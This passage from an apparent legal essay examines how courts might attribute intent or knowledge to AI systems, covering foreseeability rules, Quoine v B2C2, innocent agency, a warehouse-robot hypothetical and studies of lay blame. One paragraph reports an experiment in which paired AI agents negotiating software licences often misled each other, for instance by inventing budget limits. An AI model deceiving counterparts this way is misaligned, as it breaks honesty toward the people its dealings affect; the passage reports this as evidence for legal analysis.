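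Lagioia and Sartor would also let courts apply a *foreseeability rule* and presume that offenders intended a result if they acted with full awareness and the result was highly likely and could have been anticipated. The rule would make intention easier to prove, but agents don't always anticipate the results they could have anticipated. Parliament rejected similar reasoning for English juries in 1967, when it reversed part of *DPP v Smith*. Because the presumption requires awareness, courts can't use it to establish the awareness that a model-free policy may lack.

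### Attribution without a machine mind

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, regard intent as a tool for allocating responsibility and think it is a mistake to look for a machine's mental state at all. Courts already attribute intent to companies, which have no minds, and enforce contracts according to what people appeared to agree to. Gervais and Nay would treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, then assign responsibility to the people behind it. A court would consider how independently the system acted, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where its owner deployed it.

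They support this with two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a web server while the experimenters introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted files. It never switched to a different goal in 50 trials, even when it gave up. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences and often misled each other, for example by inventing budget limits.

Persistence of this kind is decent evidence of an aim but poor evidence of foresight, because an agent can work round one obstacle after another without predicting what else its methods will damage. Treating unexplained behaviour as a reason to find intent is also risky outside civil law. It may be fair to make a company pay compensation when it can't explain its own product, but in a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove intent, and it can't do that if nobody understands the network.

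Gervais and Nay largely agree. They reject machine guilt because a machine can't be blamed or punished in a morally meaningful way. They propose asking instead whether the people who deployed it were reckless. The more evidence there is that AI agents pursue goals in unexpected ways, the harder it is for those people to deny knowing about the risk.

In their 2024 essay *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin go further towards objective standards. They compare AI programs to agents that lack intentions but create risks for people. Gervais and Nay report that Ayres and Balkin see two ways for the law to deal with such agents. It can ascribe an intention to them, or it can hold someone to a standard of conduct, usually reasonableness. Either approach avoids the question of whether the machine foresaw the harm. A customer could recover the price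 of the glass by showing that a careful company would have moved the crate or penalised the robot for breaking the glass. But for crimes that require actual awareness, a reasonableness standard can't replace proof of what somebody knew.

### Whose knowledge counts, and when

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court decided a dispute about an automated decision by looking at a programmer's mind. B2C2 traded cryptocurrency through software that quoted an extreme price if it had no market data. A fault at Quoine's exchange left the software without that data, and it sold at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that the contracts were void because the traders on the other side had made a mistake that B2C2 knew or should have known about.

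Ashton explains that the Court of Appeal treated the software as deterministic: the same input always led to the same output. The court therefore considered what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the program, nine months before the trades. It asked whether he had known that anyone accepting the extreme price would be doing so by mistake, and had designed the program to take advantage of this. Quoine lost because it could not show that he had. Lord Mance, the only dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

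A robot with a frozen table is deterministic too, because it always takes the aisle with the higher number. But its programmer never chose the numbers 8 and 5, and may not have known that the warehouse had a crate. The reasoning in *Quoine* fits software whose author decided in advance what it should do in a given situation. Ashton cites a suggestion that courts should treat a learning system more like an employee or other agent acting for the programmer.

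In the warehouse, the manager's knowledge is likely to matter more. She can't be an accessory, because the robot commits no crime. But under the doctrine of innocent agency, which Lagioia and Sartor discuss, a person who deliberately uses a blameless agent to commit an offence is guilty of it herself. If the manager has seen a week of breakages and sends the robot down the short aisle again, she foresees the damage as clearly as the forklift driver would, though what she learned that week can be held against her only for later trips.

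In the worker's case, it matters whether the court considers a single trip or the decision to deploy the robot. Ashton notes that small risks add up when a machine repeats an action. If each trip has a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring someone, the probability of at least one injury is 95% over 3,000 trips and 99.9% over 7,000. A manager who knew the risk and scheduled 7,000 trips would know that somebody was almost certain to get hurt. Read literally, the virtual-certainty test for intent might cover her. Most lawyers would probably resist that conclusion, since a company that builds a long tunnel may also expect a serious accident without intending one. Recklessness is a more natural charge, and a prosecutor could prove it from her own awareness of the risk, regardless of what the robot's network had computed.

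### What laypeople attribute to machines

In common-law countries, jurors would often decide these questions, and psychologists have tested how readily people attribute mental states to machines. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart gave 347 participants a story about an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. Participants were more willing to say that the system knew of the risk, and to blame it, when the story described it as more sophisticated. They also shifted some of the blame away from its human user. Ashton and Franklin mention a study by Kneer in which laypeople were comfortable describing an algorithm's behaviour as deceptive. They also say that people in their own experiments attributed intent to algorithms and humans in much the same way.

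Laypeople's judgements about whether a side effect was intentional can depend on whether it was harmful, not only on whether it was foreseen. In a study published in 2003, Joshua Knobe told 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approved a profitable plan, knowing how it would affect the environment but not caring. When the effect was harmful, 82% said he had brought it about intentionally, but only 23% did when it was beneficial, though he foresaw it equally clearly in both versions. A jury might likewise be quicker to find that a robot meant to injure a worker than that it meant to break a crate, even if the robot's network predicted only the breakage.

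These studies may help lawyers anticipate verdicts, and they show that people use words such as "know" and "intend" quite freely about machines. They can't establish what any machine foresaw. Participants in the fertiliser study learned from a story what the system could do, whereas the two sides in a trial would be arguing about that.
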